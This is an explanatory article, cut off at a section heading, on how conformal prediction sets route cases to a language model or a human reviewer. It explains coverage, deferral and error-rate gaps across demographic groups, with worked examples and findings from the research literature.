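# Unequal automation and error rates across demographic groups when prediction sets route cases to a language model or a human reviewer

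## How a prediction set decides who handles a case

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a classifier's output for a given case into a list of plausible labels, called a *prediction set*. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the method from the late 1990s on. For a photograph of a rash, the set might contain one diagnosis or five, and its size gives a doctor a rough idea of how certain the prediction is.

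Many system designs use the number of labels in the prediction set to route cases. If the set contains exactly one label (a *singleton*), the system acts on that label without review. If it contains several, the system sends the case to a human reviewer or a second model. The *deferral rate* is the share of cases sent on in this way.

The singleton rule doesn't refer to anyone's age, sex or race, yet it can treat groups very differently. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) audits models that screen survey respondents for heart disease. The rule would send 3.5% of adults aged 18 to 39 to a clinician, compared with 58.6% of those aged 60 and over. The model was wrong for 44% of the older adults it would handle alone.

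### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give it as a recipe that takes a few lines of code. The user picks an error rate α, say 0.1, and then:

1. Trains a classifier on one part of the data and holds back another part, the *calibration set*, whose true labels are known. Their running example holds back about 500 cases.
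2. Gives every calibration case a *nonconformity score*, a number for how badly the true label fits the case according to the model. The simplest score is one minus the probability that the model put on the true label. If the model gave the right answer 0.92, the score is 0.08. If it gave the right answer 0.15, the score is 0.85.
3. Sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". With 500 cases and α = 0.1 this is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the 451st score. That score is the *threshold*.
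4. Takes a new case, scores every possible label for it, and puts into the prediction set each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

*Coverage*, the share of cases whose true label is in the prediction set, is guaranteed to be at least 1−α. If no scores are tied, it is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With α = 0.1 and 500 calibration cases, coverage is between 90% and 90.2%.

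The guarantee holds for any model, however bad. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the intuition in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. If the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution, the new case's score is equally likely to land at any of the 501 ranks. The chance that it lands at rank 451 or lower is therefore 451/501, just over 90%. This reasoning does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model produces larger sets. If the scores were random noise, the method would still reach 90% by returning a large random selection of labels every time.

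In practice, the main concern is the exchangeability assumption, which fails if an office calibrates on last year's cases and then changes its eligibility rules. Very small calibration sets cause a different problem. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine calibration cases, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label.

The guarantee is also only an average, over new cases and over the random draw of the calibration set. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly present it as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Using a single threshold for everybody (*pooled calibration*) also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each group. In the cardiovascular audit, the models met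 the overall target of 90%, but coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men, and 99% for the youngest adults and 82% for the oldest.

### A yes/no example

In an invented example, a benefits office uses a model to estimate, for each claim, the probability p that the claimant is eligible. Of the two possible labels, "eligible" has the score 1−p and "not eligible" has the score p. The office calibrates on 500 past claims with α = 0.1, and the 451st smallest score is 0.70.

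The set then includes "eligible" whenever p is at least 0.30 and "not eligible" whenever p is at most 0.70. Every claim with p from 0.30 to 0.70 gets both labels and goes to a caseworker. The table shows where four claims go under this threshold and a lower one.

| Probability of eligibility | Set at threshold 0.70 | Set at threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | eligible | eligible |
| 0.65 | both labels | eligible |
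| 0.45 | both labels | empty |
| 0.10 | not eligible | not eligible |

With only two labels and this score, the singleton rule at 0.70 is the same as a plain confidence cutoff that automates a case if the model assigns more than 70% probability to one label. Conformal prediction adds a way to choose the cutoff from data so that coverage comes out at 90%.

When coverage is 90%, the share of automated decisions that are right can be lower. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the misses occur among the singletons. If half of the claims get both labels and coverage is exactly 90%, the misses make up 10% of all claims but all fall in the automated half, so one automated decision in five is wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out this error rate formally for yes/no tasks, after finding that earlier papers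 had used conflicting formulas for it. The same arithmetic reproduces the worst error rate in the cardiovascular audit. Coverage for the oldest adults was about 82%, so about 18% of them had a set without the true label, and about 41% had singletons. Dividing 0.182 by 0.414 gives an error rate of 44% among their automated decisions.

### Empty sets

At a threshold of 0.40, the prediction set includes "eligible" if p is at least 0.60 and "not eligible" if p is at most 0.40. If p is between those values, the set contains no label.

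Empty sets occur when the model is right more often than the target requires. A score below 0.50 means that the model gave the true label more than half of its probability, so its best guess was right. If it guesses right on clearly more than 90% of the calibration claims, the threshold, which is the 451st score, falls below 0.50 and no claim can get both labels. If it guesses right less often than that, the threshold is above 0.50 and no claim can get an empty set. A single threshold therefore can't produce both empty sets and two-label sets, but separate thresholds for separate groups can. When the cardiovascular audit tried separate thresholds, 9.5% of the youngest adults got empty sets, compared with none under pooled calibration.

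The literature does not agree on where to send cases with empty prediction sets. Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, defers a case only if its set holds more than one label. Under that rule, the benefits office with a threshold of 0.40 would send no claims to a caseworker, not even those at 0.45 and 0.55, about which the model is least sure. Tasar notes the alternative of deferring every case except those with exactly one label in the set. The choice hardly mattered in that study, where under 1% of sets were empty at α = 0.10, but Tasar warns that it matters more once α goes above 0.2. In one variant, Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by always including the top label, so a router would automate the cases whose sets would otherwise be empty.

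Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept singletons and reject the rest, which seems the safer default. They call a two-label set an "ambiguity rejection" and an empty one a "novelty rejection", because they take an empty set to mark a case unlike anything in the training data. Whether it does depends on the score. When the score is one minus the probability, the empty sets in the benefits office fall on claims with probabilities near 0.50, which are ambiguous and may not be novel. An auditor who finds empty sets in the log should check the probabilities behind them before concluding that the claimants are unusual.

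### Where a language model's scores come from

The recipe needs a number for every label, but a language model produces text. When a question has fixed options, the numbers can come from the model's logits, the raw values it computes at each step for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) ask Llama 2 a four-choice question, read the logits of the first output token for the letters A, B, C and D, and use a softmax function to convert them into positive probabilities that add up to one. The score is one minus the probability of the correct option. The options could also be "eligible" and "not eligible".

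These probabilities are often unreliable. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, note that logits can be overconfident and can favour some option letters over others. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary, so a router defers more cases to human reviewers.

Companies that serve a model over the internet may not return token probabilities. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) instead asks the same question many times and bases the score on how often each option comes back. This requires repeated calls for every case and gives a coarse scale, because ten samples allow only eleven different frequencies. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) also samples answers but takes its scores from the model's internal representations, which requires access to them. It also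 covers open-ended questions, by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing. For these questions, the sampled answers may not include a correct one, and then no threshold can put one into the set.

Asking the model how confident it is would take even less computation. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tried this with a small, two-billion-parameter model. Across 10,705 answers, its self-reported confidence took just 8 distinct values, and a separate call asking the model to judge its answer produced 13. With so few values, a threshold can be adjusted only in coarse steps. Their own gate uses a small add-on trained to predict whether an answer is correct, rather than a prediction set. They set a cutoff on a validation sample to reach a target accuracy among the automated answers. Operators probably care most about this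 accuracy, but the method lacks the finite-sample guarantee that conformal prediction gives for coverage.

### Tasks with many labels

When there are ten or fifteen possible labels, single-label sets can be so rare that the strict rule of accepting only those sets automates almost nothing. Designers then keep the model's answer if the set has at most k labels and send the other cases to a human reviewer. Tasar suggests k = 2 as a default.

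Vishwakarma and colleagues tested deferral as a side experiment to their main proposal, which is to ask the model a question again with only the options in the prediction set. Here they kept the original answers, aimed for 95% coverage, and varied the cutoff in two settings. Microsoft's Phi-3 answered ten-option questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and Google's Gemma-2 answered fifteen-option questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They compared ordinary logit scores with a learned score from a small neural network, trained on the model's internal state to make the sets as small as possible. The figures below are calculated from the share of questions and the accuracy that they report for each set size.

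| Largest set the model keeps | Phi-3, 10 options, logits: deferred / accuracy on kept | Gemma-2, 15 options, logits: deferred / accuracy on kept | Gemma-2, 15 options, learned score: deferred / accuracy on kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 label | 82% / 96% | 98% / 100% | 87% / 98% |
| 2 labels | 68% / 87% | 94% / 95% | 82% / 97% |
| 5 labels | 33% / 70% | 87% / 94% | 72% / 92% |
| 10 labels | 0% / 58% | 65% / 74% | 52% / 81% |

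For Phi-3, raising the maximum set size for automation from one label to two increases the automated share from 18% to 32% and the error rate among automated answers from about 4% to 13%. When the cutoff is above one, the set can contain the correct label while the model still picks a wrong one from it, so the 95% coverage target is an even weaker guide to automated accuracy than it is for single-label sets.

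Choosing a different score can change the deferral rate substantially, even with the same model and coverage target. With Gemma-2 and a cutoff of five labels, the learned score defers 72% of questions, while the logits defer 87%, with nearly the same accuracy on the questions the model keeps. With Phi-3, the two scores hardly differed. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a score designed to produce more singletons, and reports that it can often cut the share of non-singleton sets by a large fraction, such as 20%, with only a small increase in average set size.

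The exact percentages deserve less weight. The 100% in the table is based on six of roughly 395 questions. Both models are small and date from 2024, and a current model would get more questions right and produce smaller sets. No reviewer took part, because Vishwakarma and colleagues assumed that whoever receives a deferred question answers it correctly. Exam questions also have no demographic groups to compare.

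### A switch or an aid

So far, the prediction set has been treated as a *switch* that determines who decides a case. Whoever gets a deferred case need never see the set. Much of the research on prediction sets and people instead studies the set as an *aid*, where a person decides every case and sees the set each time. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways in which people use it. Some form their own judgment and then check whether it is in the set, while others start from the set and consider only the options in it.

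Papers on fairness often cite results from one arrangement to support claims about the other, which is risky because a large set has different consequences in each. Suppose the model returns larger sets for older claimants. If the sets are used as an aid, older claimants' caseworkers get vaguer help than younger claimants' caseworkers, but a human decides every case. If the sets are used as a switch that sends cases with large sets to a human, older claimants get more human decisions and younger ones get more automated decisions. Whether that is a benefit or a burden depends on how good and how quick the reviewers are.

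The evidence for the two uses is also uneven. Prediction sets used as an aid have been tested in experiments with people, including the preregistered randomized trials in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell et al., 2024). *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) extends this work by replacing the person with a language model. The evidence on prediction sets used as a switch consists mostly of calculations of whose cases would be deferred. Tasar's study is the largest, with 832,000 evaluations on six datasets, but its reviewers are simulated, and each gives the right answer with a fixed probability. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) refines the switch by sending each case without a singleton set to the best-suited expert in a pool, based on the mistakes each expert has made before. The deferral rates in this literature are therefore reliable as calculations,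 but what happens to people after deferral is largely an assumption.

Some designs combine the two arrangements. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, hand some cases to an expert outright and show prediction sets for the others. They considered deferring the cases with the largest sets, which is what a switch does, but warn that the coverage guarantee then no longer holds and that nothing ensures the expert is good at those cases. They instead fix the deferral policy first, remove every case it would defer from the calibration set, and compute the threshold from the rest. The guarantee then applies to the cases that are not deferred, though still only on average across everyone among them.

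## What to measure for each group, and what each number misses

The coverage guarantee holds only on average, so anyone auditing a router has to calculate its results separately for each group, and one measure is rarely enough. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example receives 1,000 claims from people under 40 and 1,000 from people aged 40 or over. No prediction set is empty, and in each group 900 sets include the true label. Caseworkers decide the claims whose sets contain two labels, 200 from the younger group and 600 from the older group. Their accuracy is 80% on these claims and would be 85% on the claims that the model handles alone.

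| Measure | Formula, within one group | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | claims whose set includes the true label ÷ all claims | 90% | 90% |
| Deferral rate | claims sent to a caseworker ÷ all claims | 20% | 60% |
| Automated error rate | wrong automated decisions ÷ all automated decisions | 12.5% | 25% |
| Average set size | labels in all sets ÷ number of sets | 1.2 | 1.6 |
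| Final accuracy | right decisions by model or caseworker ÷ all claims | 86% | 78% |
| Unaided accuracy | right decisions if caseworkers decided everything ÷ all claims | 84% | 82% |
| Improvement | final accuracy − unaided accuracy | +2 points | −4 points |

For each measure M, the gap is the largest difference between any two groups a and b, max |M(a) − M(b)|. Here the *coverage gap* is zero, the *deferral gap* is 40 percentage points, the *set-size gap* is 0.4 labels and the *improvement gap* is 6 points. An auditor who compared only coverage would find no difference between the groups, even though older claimants would get more accurate decisions if the office had no model.

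The largest difference between any two groups can't be negative, and in a small sample it will be above zero even if the router treats all groups alike. It also tends to grow as an auditor compares more groups. Tasar reports deferral gaps 10–29% larger for groups defined by two attributes, such as sex and race, than for groups defined by one. Some of that increase may come from comparing more and smaller groups, so gaps need confidence intervals.

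### Automated error rate

The earlier calculation, in which one automated decision in five was wrong, follows from a general formula. With two labels and no empty sets, every miss is a wrong automated decision, so:

1 − coverage = (1 − deferral rate) × automated error rate

Dividing both sides by the automated share gives:

automated error rate = (1 − coverage) / (1 − deferral rate)

With 90% coverage and 60% deferral, the share of automated decisions that are wrong is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. With 90% coverage and 20% deferral, it is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. If two groups have equal coverage below 100% but different deferral rates, their automated error rates must differ. To bring the older claimants' rate down to 12.5% at 60% deferral, the office would need 95% coverage for them, but a threshold high enough to reach that would defer even more of their claims.

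Deferring more cases can make the remaining decisions less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines models that abstain when their confidence is low. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on the remaining cases, but lowered it for some of the groups that had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

If the router defers empty sets, which always miss the true label, the formula for the automated error rate must be corrected to (1 − coverage − share of empty sets) / share of singletons. With more than two labels, a set with more than one label can also miss the true label, so some misses may be among the deferred cases. For a router that automates only singletons, the uncorrected formula then gives an upper limit on the automated error rate.

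Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also show how to estimate a group's error rate on automated cases without true labels for the new cases. If the group has its own threshold, the estimate is (n × α − number of empty sets) / number of singletons, where n is the number of cases. For 1,000 women with α = 0.1, 20 empty sets and 400 singletons, it is (100 − 20) / 400, or 20%. This doesn't work under pooled calibration, which leaves each group's coverage unknown. The estimate also assumes that the coverage guarantee holds, and the office needs true labels for a sample of automated cases to check whether it does.

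An office usually calibrates once and then processes many cases, so if the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, coverage stays low for as long as the threshold is in use. To limit this risk, the same paper gives a cautious correction that replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h), where h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the target. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, an office with 500 calibration cases would have to aim for about 95.5%. If a group has fewer than 150 calibration cases, the amount subtracted is larger than α, and the formula can't provide this assurance.

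### Final accuracy

A person affected by a decision probably cares less about who made it than about whether it was right. For each group:

final accuracy = (1 − deferral rate) × (1 − automated error rate) + deferral rate × reviewer accuracy on the deferred cases

For the older claimants, this is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.78. With two labels and no empty sets, the correct automated decisions make up a share of all cases equal to coverage minus the deferral rate, so the formula can be shortened:

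final accuracy = coverage − deferral rate × (1 − reviewer accuracy on the deferred cases)

Coverage is therefore the accuracy the whole system would reach if reviewers made no mistakes. If two groups have equal coverage and their reviewers are equally good but imperfect, the group with more deferrals gets less accurate decisions. In the example, caseworkers' mistakes lower accuracy by 12 points for the older group and 4 points for the younger group.

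The office shouldn't necessarily defer fewer of the older group's claims, because lowering the threshold to do so would also reduce coverage. Deferring a claim improves expected accuracy if the caseworker is more likely than the model to be right about it. If the model is right about 60% of a batch of claims and caseworkers about 80%, automating the batch would lower accuracy.

An office has to measure reviewer accuracy on the deferred cases, separately for each group. A figure from a random sample will often be too high, because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the model. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked people to identify occupations from photographs, and the age groups that were hardest for the model were also hardest for them. The router can also affect reviewer accuracy by changing the mix of cases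 reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, gave 226 participants deferred items with different degrees of class imbalance and found that imbalance can lead to poorer decisions. An office that changes its threshold should therefore measure reviewer accuracy again.

Differences in reviewer accuracy matter more when deferral rates also differ. Suppose coverage is 90% for two groups, and reviewers correctly decide about 85% of one group's deferred cases and 95% of the other's. If the router defers 25% of each group, final accuracy differs by 2.5 points. If it defers 40% of the group with less accurate reviews and 10% of the other, the difference is 5.5 points. In a simulation with these two reviewer accuracies, Tasar found that separate thresholds could amplify the accuracy gap by up to 2.2 times.

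The formulas assume that somebody reviews every deferred case. If reviewers reach only a share r of them, r × reviewer accuracy + (1 − r) × fallback accuracy replaces reviewer accuracy in the formulas. The fallback might be the model's best guess or an automatic rejection.

### Average set size

With two labels and no empty sets, each singleton has one label and each deferred case has a set of two. The average set size is therefore (1 − deferral rate) + 2 × deferral rate, which equals 1 + deferral rate. The gap between groups in average set size equals the gap in deferral rate, so there is no need to report both.

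This equality doesn't hold in general. Empty sets lower the average, and with three or more possible labels, the average doesn't determine the deferral rate. Suppose a clinic's model always returns two diagnoses for patients in one group. For patients in a second group, it returns one diagnosis half of the time and three the other half. Both groups have an average set size of 2, but the singleton rule defers all patients in the first group and half of those in the second.

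The deferral rate is therefore the more relevant measure for a router, and average set size is more relevant when a person sees the set as an aid. Cresswell and colleagues suggest equalizing either average set size or the frequency of singletons, because in their trials differences in both went along with differences in how much people benefited. The clinic meets one of these standards exactly but falls far short of the other.

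### Improvement over unaided decisions, and maxROR

Improvement is the change in a group's accuracy when the system is used. Unlike final accuracy alone, it can show that the system lowers a group's accuracy. Liu and colleagues classify equal improvement as *substantive* fairness, which concerns outcomes, and equal coverage or set size as *procedural* fairness, which concerns how the system constructs the prediction sets.

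In a router, improvement depends only on the automated cases, provided that reviewers decide the deferred cases just as they would have without a model:

improvement = (1 − deferral rate) × (model accuracy − reviewer accuracy, both on the automated cases)

For the older claimants, this is 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.85), a loss of 4 points. If the router defers everyone in a group, the group's improvement is zero, however good or bad its reviewers are.

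Percentage points can mislead when groups start from different levels, so some researchers compare odds. The odds of a right decision are p / (1 − p), where p is accuracy. A group's *odds ratio* is its odds with the system divided by its odds without it. *MaxROR* is the largest odds ratio among the groups divided by the smallest, so a value of 1 means equal benefit. For the younger claimants, accuracy rises from 84% to 86%, which raises the odds from 5.25 to 6.14 and gives an odds ratio of 1.17. For the older ones, accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, which lowers the odds from 4.56 to 3.55 and gives an odds ratio of 0.78. The maxROR is therefore 1.17 / 0.78, or 1.50.

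The improvement gap and maxROR can give different results. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% in one group and from 80% to 90% in another, the improvement gap is zero, but the odds ratios are 1.56 and 2.25, so maxROR is 1.45. The system removed a quarter of the errors in the first group and half of them in the second. It seems best to report both numbers and the accuracies behind them.

Liu and colleagues subtract 1 from maxROR and report a percentage, so their 12% is the same as a 1.12 in Cresswell and colleagues. Both papers estimate the odds ratios with a regression that allows for correlated answers and adjusts for case difficulty. Liu and colleagues also adjust for how often the decider chose an answer from the prediction set. This is debatable, because choosing from the set is one way sets raise accuracy, and adjusting for it may remove some of the inequality that maxROR is supposed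 to capture. The ranking of methods did stay the same when they let the effect of choosing from the set vary between groups.

Two groups with nearly the same average set size can still benefit unequally from the sets. When Cresswell and colleagues had people sort biographies by occupation, one method that aims for a chosen average set size produced averages within 0.01 labels of each other for women and men. But the sets multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.91 for women's biographies and by 1.42 for men's, giving a maxROR of about 1.34.

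### Why equalized odds can miss a change of router

Many fairness audits use *equalized odds*, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. In the benefits office, these rates are the shares of eligible and ineligible claimants, respectively, whom the model labels eligible.

An auditor who calculates these two rates from the model's own predictions uses its best guess for every claim, including the claims that caseworkers will decide. Changing the threshold changes the prediction sets, and therefore who decides, but not the best guesses, so both rates stay the same in every group. In Tasar's example, a pooled threshold defers 10% of each of two groups, while separate thresholds defer 30% of one and 10% of the other. The measured difference in equalized odds is zero in both cases.

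Another option is to calculate the rates from automated decisions only, but this requires choosing how to count deferrals. Suppose the model approves 50 of 100 ineligible claimants. If it rejects the other 50, the false positive rate is 50%. If it defers them, the rate is 100% among its automated decisions but 50% among all ineligible claimants. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) discuss both versions in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* and note that dividing by all ineligible claimants effectively counts every deferral as a correct decision. That may be reasonable if the deferred cases go to a very accurate medical test, but less so if they go to a judge deciding on bail.

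Equal error rates among the automated decisions also don't guarantee that the overall process is fair. Canetti and colleagues used data on 5,278 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They deferred decisions on some defendants so that the remaining Black and white defendants had the same distribution of scores. If the scores are equally reliable for both groups, any single cutoff then gives both the same error rates. In one version, they deferred decisions on 67% of the white defendants and none of the Black defendants. Many of the deferred cases had scores near the extremes, where the tool's predictions were relatively certain.

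The other option is to calculate equalized odds from the final decisions, after review. When Tasar did this with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time in every group, the gaps differed by at most 0.01 between calibration methods. Tasar concludes that the reviewers, more than the calibration method, determine whether final decisions are fair. This seems too general. If a new threshold defers another 20% of one group's cases, and the model would have been right on about 60% of them, reviewers who are right about 90% of the time would raise that group's final accuracy by 6 points, with no change for the other group. Equalized odds on final decisions can therefore change when the router does, and an audit should report it alongside the deferral gap.

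### Is a high deferral rate a protection or a burden?

The deferral gap shows which group's cases go to reviewers more often, but not which group is better off. Liu and colleagues criticize Tasar's use of it because the simulated reviewers never perform the task, so the gap has no connection to how well anyone decides.

Deferral can be seen as a protection, because human review may catch the model's mistakes. Equalizing deferral rates could take that review away from the people for whom the model is least reliable. UK data protection law also treats human involvement as a safeguard. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unequal Uncertainty* that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people subject to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement must be able to contest those decisions and obtain human intervention. In the benefits office, most older claimants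 would get a human decision automatically, while most younger ones would have to ask for one.

Human review can also be seen as a burden. A loan applicant may wait days or weeks for a review and miss a promotional interest rate, and a job applicant may be approved after the position has been filled. Review also exposes people to the discretion of individual officers. Sargeant and colleagues point out that two equally creditworthy borrowers could go through different processes because one belongs to a group with sparser data.

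They argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, which applies to neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organization could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would need evidence that deferral does reduce them and that less discriminatory alternatives would not be enough. They list alternatives including recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and showing reviewers the prediction with a warning. Separate thresholds may not help, since Tasar found that such thresholds usually widen the deferral gap.

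This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and it concerns a system that differs somewhat from a router. In that system, a human makes every decision, and the system withholds its prediction when *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, is too high. With two labels, though, an entropy cutoff can select the same cases as a prediction set. The benefits office's threshold of 0.70 corresponds to an entropy of about 0.88 bits. The concerns about delay and discretion apply to both designs.

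Whether deferral protects a group or only delays its cases depends largely on whether reviewers are more accurate than the model on that group's deferred cases. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that they are, citing evidence that most human overrides of algorithmic recommendations are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged.

Even when review is accurate, waiting for it can harm people. Canetti and colleagues mention defendants who stay in jail while a court schedules more hearings, and note that a delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants most, including those who are very likely to repay. Deferring a case for a cheap, non-invasive medical test is easier to justify. Limited staffing can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Tasar simulated an office that could review only 10% of cases and rejected the deferred cases it couldn't reach. The gap was 40% larger than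 with unlimited review under pooled calibration, and 37% larger under separate thresholds. If a second language model takes the deferred cases, waiting is much less of a problem, and the main question is whether that model is more accurate.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, and refer them to staff. The model refers claims because of fraud risk, not because it is uncertain, but the effect on legitimate claimants is similar. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* considers how quickly claimants receive their money after a referral. To limit bias, DWP also mixes in control cases and doesn't tell staff when a referral came from the model.

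According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the assessment found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but that staff were equally likely to reject referred requests from either group. It also found that claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, though their referrals were less likely to be correct.

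Two groups can have equal rejection rates after review and still bear unequal burdens. Suppose the model refers 100 of 1,000 non-UK nationals and 50 of 1,000 UK nationals, and staff reject 30% of the referrals in each group. Then 70 non-UK nationals with legitimate requests have to wait for a review, compared with 35 UK nationals.

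## Why one shared threshold treats groups unequally

Pooled calibration applies one threshold to all groups, but each group has its own distribution of scores. If the model tends to give the true label a lower probability in one group, that group's true labels get higher scores, more of them exceed the threshold and are left out of the prediction sets, and the group's coverage falls. Its prediction sets usually get larger too, because a less certain model spreads its probability over several labels, and more than one of them can score low enough to be included.

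Suppose that half of the benefits office's claims come from people aged 40 or over and that the threshold is 0.70. The model's confidence is *well calibrated* for both age groups, meaning that when it gives its best guess a probability of 75%, for example, that guess is right 75% of the time. ("Calibrated" has a different meaning here from "calibration" in "calibration set".) The groups differ only in their mix of claims.

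| Probability of the best guess | Prediction set | Sets that miss the true label | Share of claims, under 40 | Share of claims, 40 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | one label | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | one label | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 55% | both labels | none | 10% | 30% |

Misses make up 6.5% of the younger group's claims (5% of 80% plus 25% of 10%) and 13.5% of the older group's. Coverage is therefore 93.5% for the younger group and 86.5% for the older group, which averages to 90%. The younger group has a deferral rate of 10% and an automated error rate of about 7%, compared with 30% and about 19% for the older group.

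A group with less certain predictions can have higher coverage. Suppose the older group's 75% claims became 55% claims and the threshold stayed at 0.70. The model would be less accurate for older claimants, but their coverage would rise to 99%, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one. Their deferral rate would also rise, to 80%, because the model defers cases where it can't separate the labels. Low coverage comes from confident mistakes, so an auditor who finds it in a group should look for those first.

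### Shortfalls and surpluses cancel out

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, state a *conservation law* for pooled calibration. Each group's coverage differs from the target by some amount, and these differences, weighted by group size, add up to zero:

sum over all groups of (share of cases) × (coverage − target) = 0

Pooled calibration chooses one threshold that brings overall coverage to the target. Overall coverage is the average of the groups' coverage, weighted by group size, so the groups' weighted deviations from the target sum to zero. For example, if the target is 90%, and 80% of people have 92% coverage while the other 20% have 82%, the sum is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.

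A small group's coverage can therefore be far below the target without much effect on anyone else. If a group makes up 2% of cases and has only 50% coverage, the other 98% need 90.8% coverage for the overall figure to be 90%.

The exact law assumes a very large calibration set and a negligible share of cases scoring exactly at the threshold. If many cases share the threshold score, overall coverage can exceed the target, and the weighted differences add up to the excess. This can easily happen with a language model whose stated confidence takes only a handful of values. With a calibration set of ordinary size, overall coverage may be slightly above or below 90%, and the groups' weighted differences from that actual figure sum to zero.

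The law doesn't determine which group falls short. Gao and colleagues simulated four groups that made up 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of cases. When the groups' scores differed most, the smallest group was furthest from the target in all 40 runs of each of the four set-ups. The simulations probably also gave this group the most unusual scores, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

### How large the differences must be

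The conservation law would also hold if every group had exactly 90% coverage. Gao and colleagues therefore prove a second result, a lower limit on how much coverage must vary. It depends on the threshold that each group would need to reach 90% coverage on its own:

spread of coverage ≥ local density of scores × spread of the groups' own thresholds

Here "spread" is the standard deviation across groups, weighted by their size, and the density is the rate at which a group's coverage changes as the threshold moves. Suppose two equally large groups need thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, which have a standard deviation of 0.10. If raising the threshold by 0.01 anywhere in this range adds at least half a percentage point to each group's coverage, the density is at least 0.5. The standard deviation of coverage must then be at least 5 percentage points. For example, a shared threshold of 0.70 might give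 the first group 95% coverage and the second 85%.

The proof assumes that each group's scores have a continuous distribution, with positive density everywhere between the shared threshold and the group's own. The limit depends on the lowest density in that range and gives more weight to groups whose thresholds are far from the shared one. If very few cases score in that range, the limit is close to zero, and a shared threshold does little harm even though the groups' own thresholds differ. The limit is a property of the population, so collecting more calibration cases doesn't remove it. Separate thresholds can equalize coverage, but Gao and colleagues also prove that they generally leave set sizes unequal.

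Coverage under a shared threshold was measured on three datasets, with a target of 90%. In Bias in Bios, a model sorts biographies into ten occupations. In MultiNLI, it determines whether one sentence follows from another, and in FACET, it identifies people's occupations from photographs.

| Dataset | Groups | Highest coverage | Lowest coverage | Typical distance from 90% (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
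| Bias in Bios | men and women | men, 90.2% | women, 89.9% | 0.15 points |
| MultiNLI | ten genres of text | government documents, 92.0% | *Slate* magazine, 86.7% | 1.5 points |
| FACET | four age categories, including "unknown" | younger people, 91.8% | older people, 89.0% | 0.8 points |

These differences are much smaller than the 17-point range across age groups in the cardiovascular audit. Some may be due to chance. FACET's test data include only about 190 older people, so their shortfall of one point amounts to two people. The shortfall for *Slate* is more than three times its standard error and is probably real. For men and women in Bias in Bios, a shared threshold makes almost no difference to coverage.

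MultiNLI also shows that coverage can be lower for one group than another even when its prediction sets are no larger. The average set size was about 1.23 for both government documents and the 9/11 Commission's report, but coverage was 92.0% for the government documents and 88.5% for the report.

On MultiNLI and FACET, the measured spread was about 3% above the estimated lower limit. This is weak support for the theory, because Gao and colleagues estimated the density from almost the same coverage differences that the limit is meant to predict. Their simulations are a better guide to how tight the limit is, because they knew the true distributions. With two groups whose scores followed bell curves, the spread reached 9.7 points when the lower limit was 8.5.

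Small calibration sets can make the differences between groups look larger than they are. On FACET, the underlying spread exceeded the random variation from the choice of calibration cases only when there were at least about 450 of them. On Bias in Bios, where the spread was tiny, that required about 7,000 cases.

### Accuracy on the cases the model keeps

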